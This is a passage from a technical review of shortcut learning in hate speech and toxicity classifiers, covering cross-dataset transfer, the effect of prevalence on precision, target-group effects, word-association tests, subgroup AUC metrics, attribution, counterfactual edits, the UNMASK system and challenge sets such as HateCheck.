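The choice of posts and real differences in vocabulary probably explain much of the association between AAE and the "offensive" and "abusive" labels, while misjudged uses of a reclaimed word probably explain most of its association with "hateful" in Founta and colleagues' dataset. A better test would use a random sample of tweets, authors who had stated their race, and annotators who know the dialect and can see the conversation. Better annotators could correct the labels, and some researchers have tried to do so by relabelling AAE tweets automatically. But correct labels would not be enough if the search still collected mainly AAE tweets that contain swear words. The classifier would also need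 examples of ordinary AAE, much as Dixon and colleagues' classifier needed examples of ordinary sentences with the word "gay".

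## Performance on other datasets and on random samples of posts

A cross-dataset test runs a classifier on posts that another team collected and labelled. Wiegand and colleagues and Arango and colleagues both reported steep drops in such tests. Shortcuts can cause a drop, but so can three other differences between datasets:

- The second team may have used a different definition of abuse, so that a decision that was correct under the first definition counts as an error.
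- The new posts may attack other groups or concern other topics, using words that the classifier has never seen.
- Abusive posts may be rarer in the new dataset, which lowers precision even if the classifier is just as good at recognising them.

These differences usually occur together, so a drop in the score does not by itself show that a classifier learned a shortcut.

### Which classifiers transfer

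*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviewed cross-dataset studies published since 2018, in which every kind of model did worse on unfamiliar datasets. One neural network that had beaten earlier models on six datasets lost more than 30 points of macro F1. In experiments with four datasets, BERT lost between 2 and 30 points.

Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021), in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize...*, compared four kinds of classifier on nine English datasets. They first matched similar labels, such as "sexism" in one dataset and "misogyny" in another. BERT and its relative ALBERT tended to perform best on datasets they weren't trained on, though simpler models did better on some pairs of datasets. Classifiers trained on broad labels such as "toxic", "abusive" or "offensive" transferred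 better than those trained on "hate speech". Classifiers that did well on held-out data from their own dataset also tended to do better on other datasets.

That last result may seem surprising, because shortcuts raise held-out scores. One likely explanation is that many datasets share the same cues. Swear words predict the label in most collections of offensive posts, so a classifier that mainly reacts to swearing can do well on several of them. A cross-dataset test exposes a shortcut only if the second dataset lacks the artefact that the shortcut relies on.

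Researchers disagree about which features of a training dataset help a classifier perform well on other datasets. Yin and Zubiaga cite studies in which datasets with more abuse transferred better, but in Wiegand and colleagues' experiment the datasets with the least abuse transferred best. The conflict may reflect the trade-off Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko observed between detecting more abuse and raising fewer false alarms, which can be hard to see in the overall F1 score. Dataset size seems to matter less than other factors when researchers control for them.

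Scores also depend on how difficult the test posts are. Bourgeade and colleagues trained five models on HatEval's tweets about immigrants, which come from a 2019 competition, and tested them on its test set. Macro F1 was only 38 to 42. The same models scored 57 to 69 on that test set when trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets instead. Bourgeade and colleagues think that HatEval's training and test tweets differ substantially. Arango and colleagues also tested their models on tweets from this competition, so the tweets themselves may partly explain the low scores they reported.

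### Prevalence

The effect of prevalence, the share of posts that are abusive, can be calculated exactly. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of abusive posts and 5% of acceptable ones. The table shows its results on 10,000 posts from each of two sources.

| | 35% of posts abusive | 0.7% of posts abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 3,500 | 70 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 2,800 | 56 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 325 | 497 |
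| Precision | 90% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.18 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Precision is π*r* ÷ (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*), where π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. The false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.6% for half of the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 0.7%.

Average precision depends on prevalence too. Suppose the classifier gives only three scores. The high score goes to 40% of abusive posts and 1% of acceptable ones, the medium score to another 40% of abusive posts and 4% of acceptable ones, and the low score to the rest. Flagging posts with high or medium scores gives the 80% recall and 5% false positive rate used above. Average precision is the mean of the precision at the three possible thresholds, weighted by the recall gained at each.

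| Share of posts abusive | Precision, high scores only | Precision, high and medium scores | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| 5% | 68% | 46% | 46% |
| 0.7% | 22% | 10% | 13% |

The false positive rate, recall and ROC AUC do not change with prevalence, as long as the kinds of abusive and acceptable posts stay the same. They are therefore better for comparing results across datasets, but they do not measure how many of a website's flags will be wrong.

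### Definitions

Differences in definition are especially a problem when a dataset covers only one kind of hate. Bourgeade and colleagues point out that two of their datasets, IberEval and Evalita, were labelled only for misogyny. A racist tweet that isn't misogynistic counts as acceptable in these datasets, so a classifier that correctly recognises the racism is marked wrong.

A dataset's written definition also doesn't reliably predict what a classifier learns from the dataset. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke the definitions of six datasets into parts, such as which groups can be targets, whether these include dominant groups like men, and whether stereotypes count. They marked which parts applied to each sentence in HateCheck, added some sentences of their own, and tested two BERT-type models trained on each dataset. They expected at least 80% accuracy on whatever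 a definition covered, because the sentences are simple.

Most of the classifiers performed poorly. Those trained on HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and Gab, missed most of the hate, including hate against groups named in the dataset's definition of hate. This was partly because HateXplain also has an "offensive" label, and accuracy improved when the researchers removed posts with that label from training. The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus, another dataset, includes hate against men in its definition, but the classifiers trained on it usually missed such hate. Only 120 of its 528 training posts that mention men were labelled hateful, and the labels were inconsistent. One post calling men trash was labelled hateful, while two similar posts were labelled acceptable.

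Classifiers trained on the Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset did best overall, but they wrongly flagged hostile sentences about white people, which the dataset's definition of hate speech excludes. This error looks like a shortcut. Of the training posts with the word "white", 746 were hateful and 394 were not, and many expressed white superiority. The classifiers had probably learned to associate the word with hate without learning who was attacking whom.

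Khurana and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other datasets and found that classifiers did not transfer better between datasets with similar definitions of hate. Definitions may still matter, because annotators may not have applied them as written. The researchers also measured only the share of hateful posts each classifier caught, which favours classifiers that flag many posts. The most successful training dataset was 54% hateful, and its advantage on other datasets shrank considerably when the researchers lowered that percentage.

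Language models can use a definition of hate speech from the prompt instead of learning one from labels. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, under seven definitions taken from platform policies, laws and theory. Overall performance was fairly stable across them. The models may have made little use of the definitions, or the test sentences, from an extended version of HateCheck, may have been too clear-cut for the wording to matter.

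### Target groups and topics

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, measured the effect of the target group while keeping other conditions similar. They built ten collections of posts, each containing hate against one group, such as women, Muslims and Arabs, or Jews. Each collection had equal amounts of hate from the same four datasets, so the mixture of websites and definitions of hate was similar across collections. They also fixed the share of hateful posts at 30%.

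They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all ten. F1 on hateful posts was often above 70 when the training and test posts attacked the same group, but below 40 when they attacked different ones. Differences in prevalence cannot explain this drop, and differences in definition are unlikely to explain much of it.

Classifiers transferred better between groups of the same type. When Yoder and colleagues combined the groups into three categories (race or ethnicity, religion, and gender or sexuality), classifiers trained on either of the first two transferred worst to the third. Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because posts often conflate the two, for example by treating Muslims and Arabs as one group. The words most typical of hate against each group also reflect stereotypes and histories specific to it, so a classifier trained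 only on racist posts has little chance to learn the vocabulary of misogyny.

The drop itself is more certain than its size. Some collections were much larger than others, with 27,960 training posts about women but only 1,816 about Christians. Yoder and colleagues also duplicated posts to fill some collections. If they did this before dividing the posts into training and test sets, as the order of their description suggests, some test posts also appeared in the training set. This would have raised the scores for matching groups by an unknown amount.

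The experiment also cannot distinguish shortcuts from gaps in coverage. In the collection about women, for example, every hateful post attacks women, while the acceptable posts either mention no group or mention women. Mentioning women therefore predicts the hateful label. A classifier will miss attacks on Muslims if it relies on this cue, but also if it has learned many genuine expressions of misogyny and nothing about Islam.

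Bourgeade and colleagues found a similar effect with whole datasets. Models trained only on tweets about race and immigration had a macro F1 of 36 to 42 on Evalita's misogyny test, where a program that never flagged anything would score about 36. Models trained on four datasets about women, including Evalita's own, scored 83 to 89, compared with 67 to 73 for models trained on Evalita alone. Some of that improvement may come from repeated tweets, because most of HatEval's tweets about women came from the Evalita and IberEval collections.

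Combining datasets can still be useful when the topics a classifier will face are unknown. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, found that models trained on several datasets together transferred better than those trained on one. The improvement may have come from covering more groups, from weakening cues peculiar to one dataset, or simply from having more training examples.

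### A random day on Twitter

Cross-dataset tests usually compare one specially selected collection with another. To better estimate how classifiers perform on ordinary posts, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022. Their dataset, HateDay, contains 240,000 tweets, with 20,000 for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and four English-speaking countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

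Only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Mean average precision was far lower on these tweets than on the tests researchers normally use:

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random tweets from HateDay | 9.4% |
| Academic hate speech datasets | 40% |
| Functional tests, made of short sentences that each probe one ability | 87.2% |

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues identified two reasons for the poor results on random tweets. The classifiers often gave high scores to posts that were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Academic datasets also emphasise different groups from those most often attacked on Twitter. The researchers concluded that the models were not fit to moderate posts without human review.

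They chose the models in August 2024, and the language models among them had only 8 billion parameters. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) is a useful update because it uses larger samples from the same day and includes GPT-5.1, a much more capable language model. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy at the time, and the first author reviewed every tweet that any of them had marked as hateful.

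In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful, or 0.29%. (The paper's main text gives 0.42%, but 0.29% matches its counts.) The 0.29% rate is less than half the rate in HateDay on the same day, which suggests that the definition of hate greatly affects how much researchers find.

GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets but also flagged a great many acceptable ones. The prompt may partly explain these false alarms. In it, the researchers told the model to flag "subtle or implicit negativity" and listed age, disability and serious disease among the protected characteristics, while the description of the annotators' rules includes none of these. The model also gave only a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers could not raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. This model and prompt are therefore unsuitable for removing tweets automatically, but another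 prompt might do better.

Among the models that gave scores, Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages. The results still varied widely.

| Language | Hateful tweets out of 30,000 | Share hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
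| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |

The figures for languages with few hateful tweets are imprecise, but prevalence cannot account for the difference between French and Turkish. Hate was about equally common in the two samples, yet Perspective's average precision was 31% in French and 2% in Turkish. A random ranking would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets, so Perspective did about 50 times better than chance in French and only 4 times better in Turkish. Possible causes include the training data, the groups under attack and the way annotators applied the definition.

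Some of the labels were also debatable. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues report that, of 423 tweets with a final label of hateful, only 103 had originally been marked hateful by all three annotators, and 169 had been marked hateful by only one. No classifier can be expected to match the final labels perfectly when trained annotators with the same instructions disagree this often.

Classifiers can still help decide which posts people should check. Across the languages, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. At a prevalence of 0.29%, moderators who read the top 320 of 10,000 tweets would find about 15 hateful ones and miss about 14. This is much more efficient than reading tweets at random, but deleting all 320 would remove about 305 tweets that are not hateful.

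### How much of the gap comes from shortcuts

Lower prevalence alone could produce a drop as large as the one from 40% to 9.4%. In the three-score example, average precision fell from 46% to 13% when the share of abusive posts fell from 5% to 0.7%, although the classifier had not changed. Many academic datasets contain much more than 5% hate, which would make the expected drop larger. The 87.2% on functional tests is also hard to compare with the other results. The version of HateCheck that Khurana and colleagues used was 61% hateful, so even a random ranking would have an average precision of about 61%.

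The 2026 results allow a rough check with real tweets. Catching half of the hateful tweets by flagging the highest-scoring 3.2% of all tweets implies a false positive rate of about 3%. Precision at that threshold is about 5% when 0.29% of tweets are hateful. If 35% were hateful and the tweets were otherwise similar, precision would be about 90%.

On academic datasets with a large share of hate, the classifiers do not reach the scores well above 40% that this calculation might suggest, probably because the acceptable posts in those datasets are harder to classify. Researchers who search for hate terms collect many posts that contain slurs or insults but are not hateful, while most random tweets contain neither. The headline comparison therefore combines a large effect of prevalence with a difference in difficulty that works in the opposite direction, so it cannot show what percentage of the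 gap comes from shortcuts.

The kinds of errors classifiers make are better evidence that shortcuts contribute. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues found that, on average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores were offensive but not hateful. Even a perfect classifier would put some non-hateful tweets there, because only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful. But offensive tweets often outnumbered hateful ones there, even though many hateful tweets had lower scores. The classifiers also gave high scores to tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. Both errors would be expected from a classifier that reacts to rude words and slurs regardless of whom a post attacks.

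Some of these errors may have other causes. Some models in the comparison were built to detect abusive language in general, so flagging offensive posts is correct for them. Errors on unfamiliar target groups can come from missing examples, as in the experiment by Yoder and colleagues. In that experiment, F1 fell by more than 30 points without any change in prevalence, so prevalence does not fully explain every failure on new data.

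Researchers could measure these contributions more directly. They could remove hateful posts at random from an academic test set until they made up 0.7% of it, to see how much of the gap comes from prevalence, and relabel both sets under one definition to see how much comes from the labels. To separate shortcuts from missing topics, they would still need tests in which a suspected cue appears without abuse, such as Wiegand and colleagues' tweets about football and sport. The classifier in that study wrongly flagged most of those tweets, which neither low prevalence nor unfamiliar vocabulary can explain.

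## Methods for finding shortcuts in a dataset or a model

A drop in performance on new data does not show which cue a classifier relied on. To find the cue, researchers can search the training data for words that predict the label, compare the classifier's errors across groups of posts, or change a suspected cue and check whether the prediction changes. Only the last method directly tests whether the prediction depends on the cue. A classifier may ignore a word that predicts the label, and it may make more mistakes on posts about Muslims because those posts are harder to judge, without reacting to the word "Muslim" at all.

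### Words that predict the label

Pointwise mutual information compares the share of a word's posts that have a label with the share of all posts that have it:

PMI(word, label) = ln [P(label | word) ÷ P(label)]

A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. The formula doesn't adjust for how many posts contain the word, so a word that appears only once, in a toxic post, gets the highest possible score. Researchers usually exclude words below a minimum frequency, but the cutoff is arbitrary.

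Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a significance test that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. Gardner and colleagues assume equally common labels, so their p₀ is 1 divided by the number of labels. For a dataset in which 10% of comments are toxic, p₀ for the toxic label is 0.1. The table applies both measures to three words in a hypothetical dataset of this kind.

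| Word | Comments with the word | Share toxic | PMI | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare misspelling | 1 | 100% | 2.30 | 3.0 |
| "gay" | 100 | 60% | 1.79 | 16.7 |
| "you" | 5,000 | 13% | 0.26 | 7.1 |

PMI ranks the misspelling first, even though it appears in only one comment and any comment has a 10% chance of being toxic. The z-test needs a strict threshold because, when researchers test a whole vocabulary, some words will pass an ordinary threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the significance level by the number of words. With 28,000 words and a significance level of 1%, a word needs a z of about 5 to pass. "Gay" and "you" pass, but the misspelling does not.

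On SNLI, the natural language inference dataset, this test found many more associated words than PMI did, including common words such as "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical association to the 50 with the weakest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the first set, so the model had learned something from these associations. However, a one-word input is unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

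The z-test's result depends on the number of posts as well as the strength of the association. Suppose the people who build a balanced dataset discard 20% of the acceptable posts that contain a certain word. By Gardner and colleagues' formula, 1 ÷ (2 − 0.2), or 55.6%, of the remaining posts with that word are toxic. With 500 such posts, z is 2.5 and the test does not detect the bias. With 5,000, z is 7.9 and the test detects it, although the bias is the same. In a very large dataset, the test may flag most common words, so researchers also need to look at how far each word shifts the probability of the label.

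### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues consider every correlation between a single feature, such as a word, and the label spurious, meaning that a model ought not to rely on it. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label, and argue that understanding language is such a task. "Amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and does not judge the review by that word. They accept that using the correlation helps if the only aim is to classify reviews accurately, but they want to measure whether a machine understands how people express opinions.

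Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that some words predict a label for good reason. If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive review. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the opinion just as favourable, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses the opinion. Only "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because it predicts the label but changing it would not change the label. The correlation with "pizza" is also less likely to hold elsewhere, since other reviewers could easily dislike pizza but are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint.

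Eisenstein also shows that a word can matter without correlating with the label. "Not" can reverse the meaning of a review and still be equally common in positive and negative ones. A test of single words would then miss it, although any good classifier has to take it into account.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this distinction into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word with another that fits the sentence would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without the label would produce it. A model should ignore words that score low on both, because they are irrelevant. Words with high necessity but low sufficiency are part of the evidence, and a model should use them together with their context.

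In toxicity data, the word "football" is irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic. "Idiot" is necessary to make "you are an idiot" toxic, but it is not sufficient, because "I was an idiot to buy this car" attacks nobody else. Identity terms are less clear-cut. Replacing "Muslims" with "Mondays" in "I hate Muslims" removes the hatred, but replacing it with "Jews" does not. A hate speech classifier therefore has to detect that a post mentions a group without treating the mention itself as hateful.

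Another objection is that Gardner and colleagues' reasoning also applies to phrases. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy dataset in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word is equally common under both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then misread "not very good". If a word is spurious because context can change its meaning, so is any phrase. A dataset without any such correlations would contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that the usual meaning of a word or phrase is a sensible guess when a text provides little context.

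The causal definition is more useful for moderation than Gardner and colleagues' definition, because moderators want a classifier to treat "idiot" as evidence of abuse, as long as its output also depends on who is calling whom an idiot. The z-test is still a good way to list suspicious words, but people have to decide which are artefacts.

### Comparing errors between groups

An analysis of a trained classifier's errors can show what the classifier does, which a word list cannot. Borkan and colleagues compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, which they call the background. They use three versions of ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. The versions differ in which of the two sets each comment comes from.

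| Measure | Toxic comments | Acceptable comments | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | Poor separation within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Mention the group | False alarms about the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Mention the group | Background | Missed toxicity in comments about the group |

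Suppose that a classifier gives these scores to eight comments:

| | Toxic | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.50, 0.70 |
| Background | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.30 |

Subgroup AUC is 1 because both toxic comments about the group score higher than both acceptable ones. BNSP AUC is also 1. BPSN AUC is only 0.75 because, in one of its four pairs, the acceptable comment (0.70) scores higher than the toxic one (0.60). Any threshold low enough to catch all the toxic comments therefore also flags that acceptable comment about the group.

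An early version of Perspective had this fault. On Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, it had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, so an acceptable sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence with a different identity term. Jigsaw added acceptable examples to the training data for a later version, which had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

These measures replaced pinned AUC, an earlier measure from Dixon and colleagues that combined comments about a group with other comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) reports that pinned AUC fails when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. In Civil Comments, for example, 13.7% of comments that mention women are toxic, compared with 21.3% of those that mention transgender people. The newer measures are not affected because each compares toxic comments from one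 source with acceptable comments from one source.

However, all three measures can miss a shift in scores. If the acceptable comments about the group in the example had scores of 0.40 and 0.50, every AUC would be 1, but a website that flags comments scoring above 0.35 would flag both of them and neither of the acceptable background comments. Borkan and colleagues therefore add the average equality gap, which is ½ minus the probability that a background comment scores higher than a comment about the group with the same label. The gap is 0 when neither tends to score higher, and for these acceptable comments it is 0.5, the maximum. It does not detect when a group's scores are more spread out around the same average.

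A more serious limitation is that these measures treat the labels as correct, so a classifier that copies its annotators' mistakes gets good results. Researchers also have to know in advance which groups to compare.

For Civil Comments, workers identified the groups by answering questions such as which genders a comment referred to. Their answers cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for listed identity terms could miss. But *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) points out that the labels record which groups a comment mentions, not which groups it attacks. If someone calls another commenter a moron in an argument about mosques, the comment is toxic and mentions Muslims, but it does not attack them. A difference in error rates between groups may therefore partly reflect the kinds of argument in which people mention each group.

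### Worst-group accuracy

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under distribution shift, includes CivilComments-WILDS, a version of Civil Comments. This version uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each toxicity label gives 16 groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them. The training and test comments come from different articles, so a classifier cannot benefit from having seen other comments on the same article.

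Accuracy on acceptable comments about a group is 1 minus the false positive rate, and accuracy on toxic comments about a group is recall. A low worst-group accuracy can therefore mean either that a classifier wrongly flags acceptable comments or that it misses toxic ones. The ordinary BERT model that Ravuru and Srivastava trained did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, with an accuracy of 59.0%, so it missed about 41% of them. A classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) did worst on acceptable comments that mention Black people, with an accuracy of 44.0%, so it wrongly flagged 56% of them.

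The second result would be expected if the classifier had learned to associate mentions of Black people with toxicity. The first is harder to interpret. BERT may have learned to treat Christian vocabulary as a sign that a comment is acceptable. But toxic comments are a small minority in this dataset, so a model trained to minimise average loss tends to classify doubtful cases as acceptable, which lowers accuracy in every toxic group. Changing the classification threshold could improve worst-group accuracy without making the model rely less on identity terms.

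The choice of groups also limits what the measure can detect. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added groups that combine two identities with a label, such as toxic comments that mention both men and Christians, for a total of 72. Worst-group accuracy fell for every training method compared, including one that had used the eight identities in training. Some fall is to be expected, because adding groups can never raise the minimum, and small groups give noisy estimates. None of the 72 groups would reveal a shortcut based on dialect or swear words.

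### Tracing a prediction to its causes

Attribution methods use a model's internals to estimate what influenced a particular prediction. Feature attribution scores each word in a post by how much the output would change if the model's numerical representation of that word changed slightly. Instance attribution ranks the training posts by their influence on the prediction. It estimates this influence from how the prediction would change if a training post had more weight in training, or from how similar the model's representations of the training post and the classified post are.

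Feature attribution shows only words in the post under examination, while instance attribution identifies influential training posts without showing what made them influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) combine the two methods in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* by highlighting the influential words within influential training posts. In their illustration, a model wrongly classifies "yo! that's sick" as toxic. The combined method finds the training post "shut up!" and highlights the exclamation mark.

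The researchers tried all three methods on a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 tweets from Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues' dataset. They saw no obvious pattern when they looked through the influential training tweets. After they excluded words from a hate speech lexicon, feature attribution most often highlighted full stops, "you", "@", "the", colons and "&" in misclassified tweets. The combined method highlighted "@", "white", "trash", exclamation marks, "you" and "is".

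To check whether the classifier relied on these tokens, Pezeshkpour and colleagues replaced each one with a blank and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions, "you" 13.6%, "the" 12.7% and "@" 10.5%, compared with 1.8% for a random word. The classifier was evidently sensitive to words and symbols that have little to do with abuse.

Some of this sensitivity is justified. "White trash" is an insult, so removing "white" can properly change the classification, and "you" helps show that a tweet is addressed to someone. The result for "the" is the clearest sign of a shortcut. The percentages combine changes from toxic to non-toxic with changes in the other direction.

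In a user study, Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked nine graduate students to identify artefacts they had planted in film reviews, such as certain first names that appeared only in positive ones. The students worked from reviews that the model had misclassified because the planted cue no longer matched the label. They identified 3.7% of the artefacts with instance attribution, 31.6% with feature attribution and 47.0% with the combined method. The researchers consider the main limitation of their approach to be that it needs test examples in which the shortcut fails.

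### Editing the suspected cue

In a counterfactual edit, researchers change one thing about a text and compare the model's predictions before and after. Masking a word is a crude example. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two tests that use such edits. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man", and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label, and the prediction should change too.

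The right test depends on whether the cue is irrelevant or necessary to the label. Joshi and colleagues point out that removing a necessary word should change the prediction, so a change is not evidence of a shortcut. To test whether a model relies on "idiot" alone, researchers have to keep the word and rewrite the rest so that the sentence is harmless. The new wording may then cause errors unrelated to "idiot".

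In natural language inference, models tend to assume that a hypothesis follows from a premise if the two share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of misleading pairs from the ordinary test data, but on only 56.2% of those from a specially built test. The special test also used constructions that were rare in the training data, such as "probably the artists saw the authors", so its low score exaggerates how much the model relied on shared words. The same caution applies to hand-written tests for toxicity classifiers.

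### UNMASK: automatic discovery and verification

All of these methods leave people to suggest the cues or interpret the results. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a system that proposes possible shortcuts and then tests whether a classifier depends on them. For Civil Comments, it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, reads 5,000 training comments in small batches without seeing their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short Python rule that is either true or false of any comment. A similar rule for film reviews is true if the review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". For Civil Comments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns.
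2. The system removes duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that do not. The system then merges rules with similar descriptions that apply to many of the same comments, which leaves 223.
3. It runs the rules on 70% of the comments and keeps those that are significantly associated with a label after a correction for the number of tests. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5. It repeats the test on the other 30% to weed out chance findings, then selects the ten best rules by odds ratio, coverage and precision.
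4. It runs the trained classifier on comments where the pattern and the label conflict, such as acceptable comments with an identity term. If the classifier predicts "toxic" no more often there than for comments without the pattern, the system drops the rule.
5. GPT-4o edits comments to remove the pattern while preserving the label. The rule confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. The pattern counts as exploited if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

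The written rules make the results reproducible, since anyone can run them on any comment without querying a language model again. Unlike a list of single words, the rules can also express counts and combinations of conditions.

On Civil Comments, all ten selected patterns counted as exploited by both BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows some of the results for BERT.

| Pattern | Average drop in the probability of "toxic" |
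|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" and "stupid" | 66.8 points |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | 52.1 points |
| Terms for sexual orientation | 49.4 points |
| Religious keywords | 43.0 points |
| Frequent use of "you" | 39.7 points |
| Interjections and exclamations | 24.3 points |

Six of the ten rules contain words for identities labelled in CivilComments-WILDS. Together they cover six of the dataset's eight identities, all except male and female, although the system had no access to the identity labels. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the identities. Insults predict toxicity more reliably than identity terms do, so they rank higher by PMI. A longer list might have included identity terms, and GPT-4o may have known from published research that such terms are suspect in toxicity data.

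Each drop in the table is an upper limit on one pattern's effect, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns in a comment at once. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, BERT still counted as exploiting nine of the ten patterns, all except interjections.

A larger problem is that the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from legitimate evidence. Derogatory terms had the biggest effect, but insults are part of what a toxicity label measures. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that their method does filter out such words, citing its results on two collections of film reviews. There the system found patterns strongly associated with the labels, such as "superb" and "terrible". It had enough examples to test 13 of them on BERT and classified none as exploited. The average change in probability was less than one percentage point.

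Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are what a sentiment label measures. By that reasoning, the test should not have flagged insults either. A better explanation may be that BERT recognised the same opinion in the reworded reviews but often missed toxicity once the familiar insults had gone. This would fit Yin and Zubiaga's finding that BERT misses much implicit abuse. The edits may also have made the comments milder. A reviewer who audited 50 edited comments judged that 49 had kept their label, but the audit covered only five edits per pattern and did not measure whether a comment had become less toxic.

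A negative result can also be wrong. The pattern from natural language inference that combines "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" did not count as exploited, but the test used only 27 edited pairs. Removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, more than twice the 3-point minimum, but the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. UNMASK can therefore miss rare shortcuts. It will also miss any shortcut that nobody can express as a simple rule, including most of those based on topic or style.

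## Challenge sets that test for specific failures

A challenge set is a fixed collection of short texts, each written to test for a known weakness. Researchers can run any classifier on it, whereas an edit to a post tests one suspected cue in one classifier.

An ordinary sample contains each kind of post about as often as people write it, so a rare kind of failure barely affects the score. If 1% of posts quote hate speech in order to criticise it, a classifier that flags all of them loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Researchers who build a challenge set choose how many of these posts to include and score them separately, which shows that the same classifier gets 0% of them right.

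Many challenge sets also pair hateful texts with acceptable ones that share some of their wording. The sentences below follow patterns from HateCheck, the best-known challenge set for hate speech, but use milder words. The last three columns show which sentences each of three crude rules would flag.

| Sentence | Correct label | Flag "immigrants" | Flag "awful" | Flag both words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
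| Immigrants are awful. | Hateful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Immigrants are great. | Acceptable | Yes | No | No |
| These cocktails are awful. | Acceptable | No | Yes | No |
| You have to stop calling immigrants awful. | Acceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three rules catch the hateful sentence, so a test made only of hateful sentences would not reveal their flaws. The second sentence exposes the rule based on the group's name, and the third exposes the rule based on the insult. Only the fourth exposes the rule that requires both words but ignores how the sentence uses them.

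### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the tests in *HateCheck* by reviewing research on types of abuse and on classifiers' errors, and by interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was that moderation systems penalise counter-speech, such as posts that quote hate to condemn it.

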